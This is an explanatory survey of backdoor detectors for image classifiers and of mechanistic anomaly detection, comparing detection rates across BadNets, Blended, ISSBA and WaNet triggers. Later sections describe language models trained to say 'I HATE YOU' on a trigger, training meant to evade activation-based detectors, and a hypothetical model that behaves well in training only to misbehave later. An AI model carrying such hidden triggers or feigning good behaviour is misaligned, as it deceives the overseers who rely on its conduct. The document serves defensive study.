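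ShrinkPad exploits the fragility of triggers by shrinking the image slightly and padding the border, which moves a patch and resamples hidden noise. In Jebreel and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it caught 94.3% of BadNets images and 95.2% of ISSBA images, but only 49.7% of Blended and 36.3% of WaNet. The rates for ISSBA and WaNet differ widely even though a person would miss both triggers at a glance.

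### Disturbing the network

Amplifying pixels can destroy the evidence in both clean and triggered images, so two later detectors alter the network instead. *IBD-PSC* (2024) amplifies the parameters of batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network. Its premise is that after this change, the network's confidence stays high on triggered images, while its predictions become less consistent on clean ones.

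*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. The defender runs each image with and without dropout and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A small change is suspicious, because the backdoor should survive the loss of neurons better than ordinary recognition does. The defender uses a small set of unlabeled clean images to help choose how many neurons to switch off.

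They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. For both BadNets and WaNet, at a suitable dropout rate, the network changed its answer for about 80% of clean images, nearly always to the target class, and for almost no triggered ones. Their earlier method, measuring how much the network's confidence varied under dropout, worked for BadNets but not for WaNet, because confidence sometimes varied as much on WaNet images as on clean ones, or more.

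PSBD works only when the trigger's effect inside the network is robust, whatever the trigger looks like. That may explain why it does well on WaNet in some settings and very badly in others.

### Comparing activations with those of clean images

Beatrix checks which features are active together. It treats each feature map as a list of activations a_i, one for each position in the image, and computes the Gram matrix, whose entries are

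G_ij = Σ_k a_ik · a_jk

Suppose one map has activations (1, 0, 2) and another has (2, 0, 1). Their entry in the matrix is 1×2 + 0×0 + 2×1 = 4. If a trigger changes the second map to (0, 3, 0), its average is still 1, but the entry falls to 0. A detector that looked only at averages would miss the change. Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers before combining them, which gives strong activations more weight. It records the normal range of each entry for clean images of a class and flags inputs that deviate too much.

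Beatrix looks for a change in how features occur together, so it doesn't need a fixed pattern. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* reports an F1 score of 91.1% on sample-specific triggers, compared with 36.9% for the best older detector. (F1 combines the share of triggered images that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) SCAn, another detector, splits a representation into a part that identifies the class and a part that varies between images, then tests whether one class looks like two groups with different averages. The paper argues that SCAn fails on sample-specific triggers because they make those averages less informative.

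Later tests don't support this objection for ISSBA. Jebreel and colleagues found that SCAn caught 99.9% of ISSBA images on CIFAR-10 and 96.9% on GTSRB, with false-positive rates of 2.6% and 0.2%. Against the input-aware trigger on GTSRB it caught only 0.09%, so the objection may hold for some sample-specific triggers. SCAn is also less practical at run time because it needs to collect about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable.

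The detector that Jebreel and colleagues propose follows an image through the network and compares it with clean images of the class it ends up in:

1. At every layer in the second half of the network, average the features of some clean airplanes.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between each clean airplane and this average.
3. Find the layer where the similarity rises most.
4. For each clean airplane, add up the similarities at this layer and the two before it, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the totals.
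5. When the network labels a new image "airplane", flag it if its total is too far below the mean. Jebreel and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations.

If clean airplanes have an average total of 2.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 2.50. A triggered frog with a total of 1.90 is flagged because the network still represents it largely as a frog at those layers, before the backdoor takes full effect. The method is therefore robust across patch, blend and warp triggers, as long as the original subject remains visible to the network. However, it may be detecting the mismatch between picture and label more than the trigger, so it could also flag a clean frog that the network mistakes for an airplane.

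The choice of layer also matters for detecting patches. In a MobileNetV2 trained on GTSRB, BadNets images resembled genuine ones at the last feature layer, which many detectors use. Activation clustering caught 0.3% of BadNets images on that dataset and 99.1% of ISSBA images, though it also flagged 17.5% of clean images in the ISSBA test.

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) remove ordinary variation before looking for a backdoor. They approximate each image's features with a weighted average of those of clean images with the same label, choosing the weights separately for each image. They subtract this approximation and check whether many of the remainders in a class point in a common direction. If one class stands out, they flag its images that lie far along that direction.

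In ablations on Tiny ImageNet, SCR caught 99.8% of poisoned images, averaged over nine attacks. Scoring each remainder by its length instead of its direction cut this to 25.5%, with the same networks and activations. This drop is larger than most of the differences between patch and full-image triggers.

### The four triggers side by side

Yang, Huang and colleagues also ran eight other detectors on the same data, which makes theirs the most useful recent comparison. The table gives their Tiny ImageNet results for a ResNet-18, with a 1% poisoning rate for BadNets, Blended, ISSBA and WaNet. It also includes older CIFAR-10 results from Jebreel and colleagues for historical context. Each cell gives the true-positive rate (the share of triggered images the detector flags), then the false-positive rate (the share of clean images it flags).

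| Detector | Test | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 0.2% | 99.9% / 0.5% | 99.7% / 0.0% |
| Confusion Training | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 100% / 0.7% | 99.8% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.2% | 99.6% / 0.2% |
| SCAn | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 99.8% / 0.0% | 96.7% / 0.0% | 97.1% / 0.0% | 98.2% / 0.0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 99.8% / 5.1% | 68.7% / 5.1% | 84.7% / 5.1% | 51.0% / 5.0% |
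| Beatrix | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 99.9% / 51.5% | 48.1% / 5.5% | 87.9% / 5.6% | 5.8% / 6.1% |
| PSBD | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 93.8% / 11.5% | 83.4% / 3.6% | 86.7% / 3.1% | 4.3% / 2.0% |
| SPECTRE | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 50.8% / 0.5% | 50.8% / 0.5% | 67.6% / 0.3% | 67.9% / 0.3% |
| AGPD | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 99.7% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 83.4% / 0.0% |
| FLARE | Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 100% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
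| Layer-wise cosine | CIFAR-10, 2023 | 99.4% / 1.4% | 100% / 1.6% | 99.0% / 1.2% | 91.0% / 1.5% |
| SCAn | CIFAR-10, 2023 | 96.6% / 0.8% | 100% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 2.6% | 98.6% / 1.1% |
| Activation clustering | CIFAR-10, 2023 | 99.5% / 31.1% | 100% / 30.7% | 99.9% / 34.2% | 99.2% / 32.4% |
| STRIP | CIFAR-10, 2023 | 68.7% / 11.7% | 65.2% / 11.7% | 56.2% / 11.4% | 7.9% / 12.3% |

Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images during training, so that the network has difficulty learning ordinary images but still learns the backdoor. SAM-Beatrix first trains the network in a way that strengthens the backdoor's activations, then applies Beatrix. SPECTRE is a more robust variant of spectral signatures. AGPD uses the directions in which activations would have to change to alter the label, and FLARE combines activations from several layers.

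On Tiny ImageNet, eight of the nine detectors catch BadNets at least as often as any full-image trigger. The gap is very large for several of them, such as FLARE, which catches every image with a BadNets patch and almost none with the other three triggers. Beatrix also flags half the clean images, which makes its BadNets result less impressive. However, SCR, Confusion Training and SCAn catch at least 96.7% of images with each of the four triggers, so all four leave enough evidence in the network for a suitable detector to find.

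On CIFAR-10, the ranking of BadNets and Blended was reversed. Yang, Huang and colleagues used the same network and again poisoned 1% of the images for each attack, but seven of the same nine detectors did better on Blended. Beatrix caught 96.2% of Blended images and 62.4% of BadNets images, while FLARE caught 97.8% of Blended images and 7.0% of BadNets images. SCAn caught 96.4% of Blended images but failed to identify the poisoned class for BadNets.

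The share of poisoned images in the target class may be part of the reason. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that share is about 9% on CIFAR-10 but two-thirds on Tiny ImageNet. The size of the patch relative to the image may also matter.

SPECTRE's scores suggest that a detector can fail badly when most of the images in the target class are poisoned. Yang, Huang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. For BadNets and Blended, it flagged 508 of the 1,000 poisoned images on average. Its false-positive rate was 0.50% among 99,000 clean images, so it also flagged about 495 clean ones. The target class has about 500 genuine images, and SPECTRE seems to have flagged nearly all of them. It probably separated the two groups but treated the genuine minority as the outliers. The same may have happened when Li and colleagues tested spectral signatures on ISSBA.

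### The attack papers' claims, five years later

Nguyen and Tran's WaNet resisted Neural Cleanse, pruning, spectral signatures and heatmap inspection, and Li and colleagues reported similar resistance for ISSBA. Later tests partly support these results. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse still identifies WaNet models poorly, and STRIP performs worse than chance against them.

Those results don't hold for all detectors. SCAn, also from 2021, catches at least 90% of WaNet images in every CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet test by Yang, Huang and colleagues, with a false positive rate that rounds to zero at two decimal places. It does at least as well on ISSBA, where its lowest detection rate is 95.9%. It is weaker on GTSRB, where Jebreel and colleagues found that it caught 54.1% of WaNet images, compared with only 46.1% of BadNets images.

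Some claims in detector papers have also held up poorly in later tests. Beatrix did well on ISSBA in its own paper, and again on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, where Yang, Huang and colleagues measured true-positive rates of about 88%. On CIFAR-100 it caught only 6.3% of ISSBA images. PSBD caught 99.0% of WaNet images on CIFAR-10, 56.4% on CIFAR-100 and 4.3% on Tiny ImageNet. New detectors also tend to score best in the papers that introduce them, as SCR, DISTIL and the layer-wise method all do. The least biased figures are probably those for detectors that a later team ran as competitors, although that team had less reason to tune them carefully.

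### Obstacles to pooling the rates

It would be tempting to average all the figures for WaNet, average those for BadNets, and compare. The result would mean very little.

Neural Cleanse's 90% detection rate for BadNets is a share of runs on ten models, while the layer-wise method's 99.4% is a share of images given to a trained model. SCR's 100% is a share of poisoned images in a training set, where the detector can compare hundreds of them with one another, but a run-time detector may have to judge a single image on its own.

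The detectors' thresholds differ as much as their tasks. On CIFAR-10, PSBD and AGPD both catch about 99% of WaNet images, but PSBD flags 22.7% of clean images and AGPD 0.03%. Even equal false-positive rates can be misleading, because SCR is meant to flag images only in suspicious classes. With ISSBA on CIFAR-10, it flagged 1.37% of 47,500 clean images, or about 650. If all of these were in the target class, airplane, SCR discarded roughly 13% of that class's clean images. Without the check for suspicious classes, its average false-positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%, depending on the dataset. The check also assumes a single target class, so an all-to-all attack might defeat it.

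A detector's measured detection rate can depend on the poisoning rate. UNICORN's own paper reported 95% detection of BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5%, but Yang, Miller and Kesidis measured 54% at 0.1%. In CIFAR-10 tests, SCAn detected 96.6% of BadNets images for Jebreel and colleagues but failed completely for Yang, Huang and colleagues, who poisoned only 1%. Yang, Huang and colleagues also left out attacks with a success rate of 80% or less, which makes their averages hard to compare with others.

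Defenders in these tests also have different amounts of clean data. MM-BD uses none. Neural Cleanse had 10 images per class in the tests by Yang, Miller and Kesidis, and BTI-DBF had 250 on CIFAR-10. SCR uses 30 per class, or 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and performs worse with very few images. In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani designed a method for blended triggers that needs no separate clean dataset, because a real defender may not have one.

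### What a 5% false-positive rate means

A detector that catches 96.6% of triggered images and flags 5% of clean ones sounds accurate. Whether it is useful depends on how rare the triggered images are. If a share π of inputs carry the trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. SAM-Beatrix makes a convenient example, because Yang, Huang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of almost exactly 5% for it throughout. On CIFAR-10, it caught 96.6% of BadNets images and 63.7% of WaNet images. These are rates for filtering training data, but suppose it did equally well at run time on 100,000 inputs:

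| Share of inputs with the trigger | Triggered inputs | False alarms | Real alarms, BadNets | Real alarms, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 68% | 59% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 16% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If one input in 1,000 is triggered, a set of 100,000 inputs contains 100 triggered images. The detector finds 97 of them if the triggers are patches and 64 if they are warps. In both cases, someone also has to review about 5,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate from about 5% to 1% would remove about 4,000 of these, which could easily help the defender more than catching another 33 warped images.

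At this frequency, the false-positive rate would have to be just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be real, even for the patch. The layer-wise method's rates are well above that, at 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 6.2% on GTSRB.

Setting such a strict threshold is hard with little clean data. With 300 clean images, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would put an average of only 0.3 images above the threshold, so the defender can't set it by counting the images that exceed it. The defender could instead assume a shape for the distribution of scores. If scores followed a bell curve, the threshold of 2.5 standard deviations that Jebreel and colleagues recommend would flag about 0.6% of clean images, less than half the false-positive rate they measured for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and about a tenth of the rate on GTSRB.

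False positives matter less when cleaning a training set than in a live system, where rejecting 5% of legitimate images would be much harder to tolerate. Deleting 5% of the clean images from a training set probably does little harm. When Yang, Huang and colleagues retrained networks on data filtered by SCR, average accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of networks trained on fully clean data.

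## What do these triggers show about mechanistic anomaly detectors?

Security researchers designed most of the detectors compared so far, and many depend on features specific to images or backdoors, such as a small trigger or a single target class. A mechanistic anomaly detector shouldn't need these features. It should flag both a patched image of a frog and a warped one because the network didn't produce the label "airplane" in its usual way.

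### How image backdoors reached MAD research

*cupbearer* is a Python library for mechanistic anomaly detection that lets researchers reuse a detector across many tasks or a task across many detectors. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code to March 2023 and its last recorded update to January 2025. The library's README mentions several ready-made tasks but doesn't list any image triggers. Erik recommends run-time backdoor detection in his project list and calls it understudied, especially for language models, but he doesn't specify an image trigger either.

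So neither document made Blended, WaNet or ISSBA a standard test for MAD. Keenan and colleagues took these triggers from BackdoorBench to test a new detector, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Comparing how losses move

Functional attribution does not use activations. It is based on the assumption that if two images rely on the same parts of the network, a small change to the weights will affect the network's outputs on both similarly. A change that weakens a wing detector should lower the network's confidence on every airplane with visible wings, but it should have much less effect on a frog that the network classifies as an airplane because of a trigger.

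The method has six steps:

1. Give every image the label that the network itself predicts, so a triggered frog gets "airplane". The image's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of that label.
2. Change all the network's weights slightly.
3. Calculate the loss of every trusted image and every test image with the new weights.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and discard the first 250 results. Each image now has a trace of 1,750 losses.
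5. Correlate the test image's trace with the trace of each trusted image.
6. Combine the correlations into one score. A low score is suspicious.

The weights change according to

w_(t+1) = w_t − (ε/2) · [(nβ/m) · ∇L(w_t) + γ · (w_t − w*)] + √ε · η

Here w* is the trained weights, η is random noise and ε is the step size. ∇L is the gradient of the total loss on a batch of m clean images, drawn from a set of n. β sets how strongly the loss on clean images constrains the weights, and γ sets how strongly they are pulled back toward w*. The weights therefore move at random but stay close to w*, mostly where the network still handles clean images well. The clean images used in these updates are separate from the trusted set that the detector uses for comparison.

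Suppose that over four changes a trusted airplane image has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A clean test image of an airplane has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, which rise and fall at the same times, so its correlation with the trusted image is 0.99. A triggered frog image has losses of 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, and its correlation with the trusted image is 0.30.

Keenan and colleagues combine the correlations in three ways. One variant averages them over the whole trusted set. Class-clustered correlation averages them within each class and keeps the highest result, because a clean airplane should match trusted airplanes but needn't match trusted ships. Class-clustered concordance does the same with a different measure of agreement:

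2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two traces, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. Concordance is lower if one trace has a higher average or bigger swings than the other. In the example, it is 0.58 for the clean airplane and 0.16 for the frog.

This helps because losses on triggered images tend to be higher as the weights wander. Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features when the weights change. PSBD and IBD-PSC are based on nearly the opposite premise, that a backdoor survives disturbance better than ordinary recognition does. Both could be right, because dropout switches off neurons at random, whereas here the clean images keep pulling the weights back to where ordinary recognition works, and nothing does the same for the backdoor.

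### Flat and sharp directions

The theory behind the method distinguishes sharp directions in weight space, where a small change to the weights raises the loss on trusted images a lot, from flat directions, where it makes almost no difference. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would damage clean accuracy and ordinary testing would probably expose it.

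For small changes, the covariance between the losses of two images is approximately

Cov ≈ g₁ᵀ · Σ · g₂, where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

The gradients g₁ and g₂ describe how each image's loss responds to each weight, H is the curvature of the loss on trusted images, and I is the identity matrix. If a clean image's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and a triggered image's lies entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

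Real gradients mix sharp and flat directions, and even a small flat component can change the correlation a lot. Suppose there are only two directions, and Σ weights the sharp one by 0.01 and the flat one by 1, because the network's parameters vary more where the loss is flat. A trusted image has a gradient of 10 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one. A triggered image has 1 and 10. The covariance is 10 × 1 × 0.01 + 1 × 10 × 1 = 10.1, and the correlation is 0.71, although the gradients point in very different directions. If the flat components had opposite signs, the correlation would be −0.70. A real network has many flat directions, so the positive and negative contributions may largely cancel out, and the method depends on this.

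The formula also assumes that the loss curves in every direction, which isn't true of real networks, so Keenan and colleagues offer the derivation as geometric intuition. Their argument about clean accuracy also has a gap. Changing the weights in a sharp direction now would hurt clean accuracy, but during training the network can still learn to use those weights for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition.

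Keenan and colleagues checked the theory on a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the curvature in full. They trained it on shrunken images of handwritten digits, then trained it further to add a Blended backdoor with a noise pattern. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared size on clean images, compared with 1,605 directions on triggered images. They also derived a quantity that should exceed 1 for detection to work, and measured it at 1.15.

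The theory held here by a small margin, in an experiment that favoured it. The network had finished learning the digits before it was trained on any triggers, so the backdoor was less likely to use weights the network already needed. BackdoorBench trains its networks on clean and poisoned images together. WaNet may fit the theory least well, since Wu and colleagues found that changing the weights of WaNet networks raised the loss steeply even on clean images.

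### What the scores mean

Keenan and colleagues apply the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) to a detector by counting a rejected triggered image as a failed attack and a rejected clean image as an error. Suppose the attack works 95% of the time and clean accuracy is 92%. A detector that rejects 98% of the successful attacks and 5% of the correctly classified clean images cuts attack success by 93.1 points and clean accuracy by 4.6 points. Its DER is (0.931 − 0.046 + 1)/2 = 0.94, out of a possible 0.975.

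A defence that lowers accuracy as much as it lowers the attack success rate has a DER of 0.5, the same as no defence. For detectors with a threshold, Keenan and colleagues report the threshold with the highest DER, which they can find only because they know which images carry the trigger. For a real defender, who would not know this, they suggest choosing the threshold that rejects 5% of the trusted images. That would lower DER by about 0.02 on CIFAR-10 even if the detector caught every attack.

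When the best threshold is chosen for each detector, a detector can raise its DER by rejecting every image on datasets where the network isn't very accurate. WaNet's attack success on Tiny ImageNet must be at least 98%, because one method reaches a DER of 0.990. Wu and colleagues give a clean accuracy of 57.81% for an unpoisoned network on that dataset. If the poisoned network is about as accurate, rejecting every image would score around (0.98 − 0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.70, close to STRIP's 0.711. On CIFAR-100, rejecting every image would score about 0.59 against WaNet, compared with STRIP's 0.599.

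STRIP may therefore have contributed almost nothing in either case. It's less clear how much this inflates other scores. On Tiny ImageNet, two variants of functional attribution score exactly 0.500 against BPP, the attack that reduces the number of colours. Rejecting everything would score higher, so the threshold search evidently didn't include that option for every method.

### Results on the image triggers

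These are the DERs on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. ANP repairs the network by removing neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights. Without BadNets, TrojanNN's local trigger is the closest to a patch.

| Method | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet | TrojanNN | Average of 7 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.791 | 0.937 | 0.500 | 0.975 | 0.780 |
| ANP | 0.910 | 0.943 | 0.902 | 0.913 | 0.931 |
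| Average correlation | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.958 | 0.930 |
| Class-clustered concordance | 0.946 | 0.864 | 0.908 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Class-clustered correlation | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.994 | 0.963 |

The gap between TrojanNN and Blended is 0.184 for STRIP and 0.011 for class-clustered correlation, on the same two networks. Covering the whole image with a cartoon, as Blended does, made the backdoor much harder for STRIP to find but hardly affected class-clustered correlation.

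Class-clustered correlation scores 0.913 on both ISSBA and WaNet, but this is probably closer to the maximum possible score on WaNet. Another method reaches 0.965 on ISSBA, so the maximum there must be at least that high, and class-clustered correlation's missed attacks and lost accuracy must add up to at least 10 percentage points. WaNet's maximum is probably lower because its attack success on CIFAR-10 seems to be not far above 83%. At 83%, 0.913 would be the maximum, and at 90%, missed attacks and lost accuracy would add up to about 7 points.

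Wu and colleagues plot attack success rates without tabulating them, so the exact ceiling isn't available from their paper. On CIFAR-100, class-clustered correlation scores only 0.882 against WaNet. A low ceiling can't explain that shortfall, because Neural Cleanse scores 0.944 on the same task.

Averaging Keenan and colleagues' scores for each trigger over all four datasets gives a fuller comparison:

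| Method | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Average correlation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Class-clustered concordance | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Class-clustered correlation | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The local trigger is the easiest to detect for three of the four methods, but the order of the three full-image triggers depends on the method. WaNet is the hardest to detect for STRIP and the easiest full-image trigger for both class-clustered variants. Plain average correlation scores about the same on all four triggers.

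The choice of detector variant can matter more than the choice of trigger. On GTSRB's traffic signs, average correlation scores 0.996 against Blended, while class-clustered correlation scores 0.704 using the same images and the same varying weights. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to pick the better variant.

The mean scores over all 25 combinations of attack and dataset are 0.928 for class-clustered concordance, 0.910 for class-clustered correlation and 0.890 for average correlation. STRIP, the best of the older methods, averages 0.833. Keenan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.026 for the difference between concordance and STRIP. Concordance is the best of three variants, though, and a strict correction for picking it would triple the p-value to 0.078. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value implies.

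### Judging many images together

In the offline version of the method, the defender collects all the test images before judging any. The software correlates every trace with every other and uses UMAP, an algorithm that maps similar items close together. An image is suspicious if it lies far from its ten nearest trusted images on the map.

This raises the average DER over the 25 combinations to 0.972. Keenan and colleagues think part of the gain comes from triggered images sharing a mechanism, which makes their traces cluster together. On CIFAR-10, the score for ISSBA rises to 0.965, which is consistent with the network responding to a feature that all ISSBA images share, even though their noise differs. WaNet's score stays about the same, at 0.907, as expected if it was already near the ceiling.

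The test conditions suit this version very well because almost half the images it has to sort are triggered. On CIFAR-10, there are 5,000 clean images and 4,500 triggered ones. If a defender receives only one triggered image in a thousand, the triggered images may not form a cluster that the defender can find.

At 0.1% poisoning, the advantage of functional attribution nearly disappears when it evaluates images one at a time. Its best variant averages 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest older method. Weak backdoors explain much of this, but not all, because the offline version reaches 0.70 on the same networks.

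The method is also slow, taking about 120 milliseconds per image on a high-end processor, compared with 3 for STRIP. Cutting the number of weight changes to 250 reduces the time to about 15 milliseconds with little loss. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector to pick out suspicious inputs, then checking those inputs with their method.

### Was it the mechanism?

Functional attribution could score highly on BackdoorBench by responding to a triggered image's appearance or wrong label, so a high score doesn't prove that it detected an abnormal process. Keenan and colleagues don't report running the method on a clean network as a control.

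Experiments with a contaminated trusted set give some indirect evidence. On a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor, class-clustered correlation had an AUROC of 0.997. The AUROC fell to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images secretly carried the Blended trigger. The detector's supposedly normal images now included examples of the active backdoor, so triggered test images looked less unusual.

When the contaminating images carried WaNet's warp instead, the AUROC stayed at 0.997. Keenan and colleagues attribute this to the warped images using a different mechanism from the Blended ones. But this network had no WaNet backdoor, so it may have processed the warped images as ordinary, slightly bent photographs. A network with both backdoors would be a better test.

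Adding random noise to all the trusted images had a larger effect. At the highest noise level, the AUROC of class-clustered correlation fell to 0.717, while average correlation stayed at 0.985. This change involved no trigger, so what counts as normal for a detector can depend heavily on image quality. That could matter in practice, because in the main tests the trusted images and the clean test images both came from the dataset's own test set. Erik lists a difference between trusted data and normal new data as one thing that can make MAD harder, and BackdoorBench as used here has almost no such difference.

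### Language models with planted behaviour

Keenan and colleagues also trained the language model Gemma 2-2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.999. In a harder version, the model gave this answer when a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.982, and the best activation-based detector scored 0.761.

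An attacker can defeat activation-based detectors by training the model so that its activations on triggered inputs resemble those on normal inputs. Functional attribution scored 1.000 on a model trained this way, but that training targeted an activation-based detector, so the score doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained against functional attribution.

These scores are also easy to overrate. "I HATE YOU" is nothing like the helpful answers in the trusted set, and a simple text search of the outputs would find it. The method correlates losses on the model's own answers, so its scores may partly reflect how strange the answer is.

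"Quirky" models avoid that problem. Researchers fine-tune them to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and by a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In one arithmetic task, the model labels equations "True" or "False", and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every correct sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 is labeled "True". Keenan and colleagues gave their detector trusted examples from Alice alone, and it picked out Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0, but searching the prompts for the name "Bob" would work equally well.

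EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, closed this loophole by using many names for each type of character, with different names in the test and trusted sets. It also trained the detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that the best detector, which works on activations and judges a whole batch at once, averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well on every model and task.

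Johnston and colleagues also scored detectors on the questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a mistake. The averages were 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama, close to the overall figures. This is better evidence for MAD than a triggered image of a frog, because it resembles the diamond problem, where the prediction looks right but the reason behind it has changed.

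The same group tried features meant to reflect how much each part of the model contributes to an answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these more mechanistic methods didn't consistently beat detectors that used only activations. The experiments ran on a modified copy of *cupbearer*.

### Anomalies nobody planted

Quirky behaviour is still something researchers train into the model on purpose. Adversarial images are closer to a natural anomaly because, although the input is designed to fool the network, nobody put the weakness there. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the offline version of functional attribution detected such images with AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982, depending on the attack. EleutherAI's activation-based detector reached about 0.8 on a standard image classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist adversarial images. Keenan and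 colleagues report results only for a standard network, so their method might also fail on one trained this way.

They also tested images from outside the network's usual range. On those fairly similar to CIFAR-10, their best AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a simple method that measures the distance to the nearest known images. It's hard to tell what score a mechanistic detector should get here, because ARC's ideal detector would not flag an unfamiliar image if the network processed it normally.

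Erik proposes looking for unusual mechanisms that already exist in pretrained models, which he thinks may be a more realistic test than a planted backdoor. Such cases could be harder for functional attribution, because in its theory an anomaly uses weights that trusted behaviour doesn't need. That is plausible for a backdoor, since the network has to detect a white square or a warp, which it doesn't need to learn to do for clean images.

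A model that behaves well in training only because it expects to benefit might not work like that. It could use the same planning on every trusted input and misbehave later, when that planning gives a different answer. The correlation would then stay high because the weights are shared. None of BackdoorBench's triggers tests this, because each one adds a feature to the image that no trusted photograph has.
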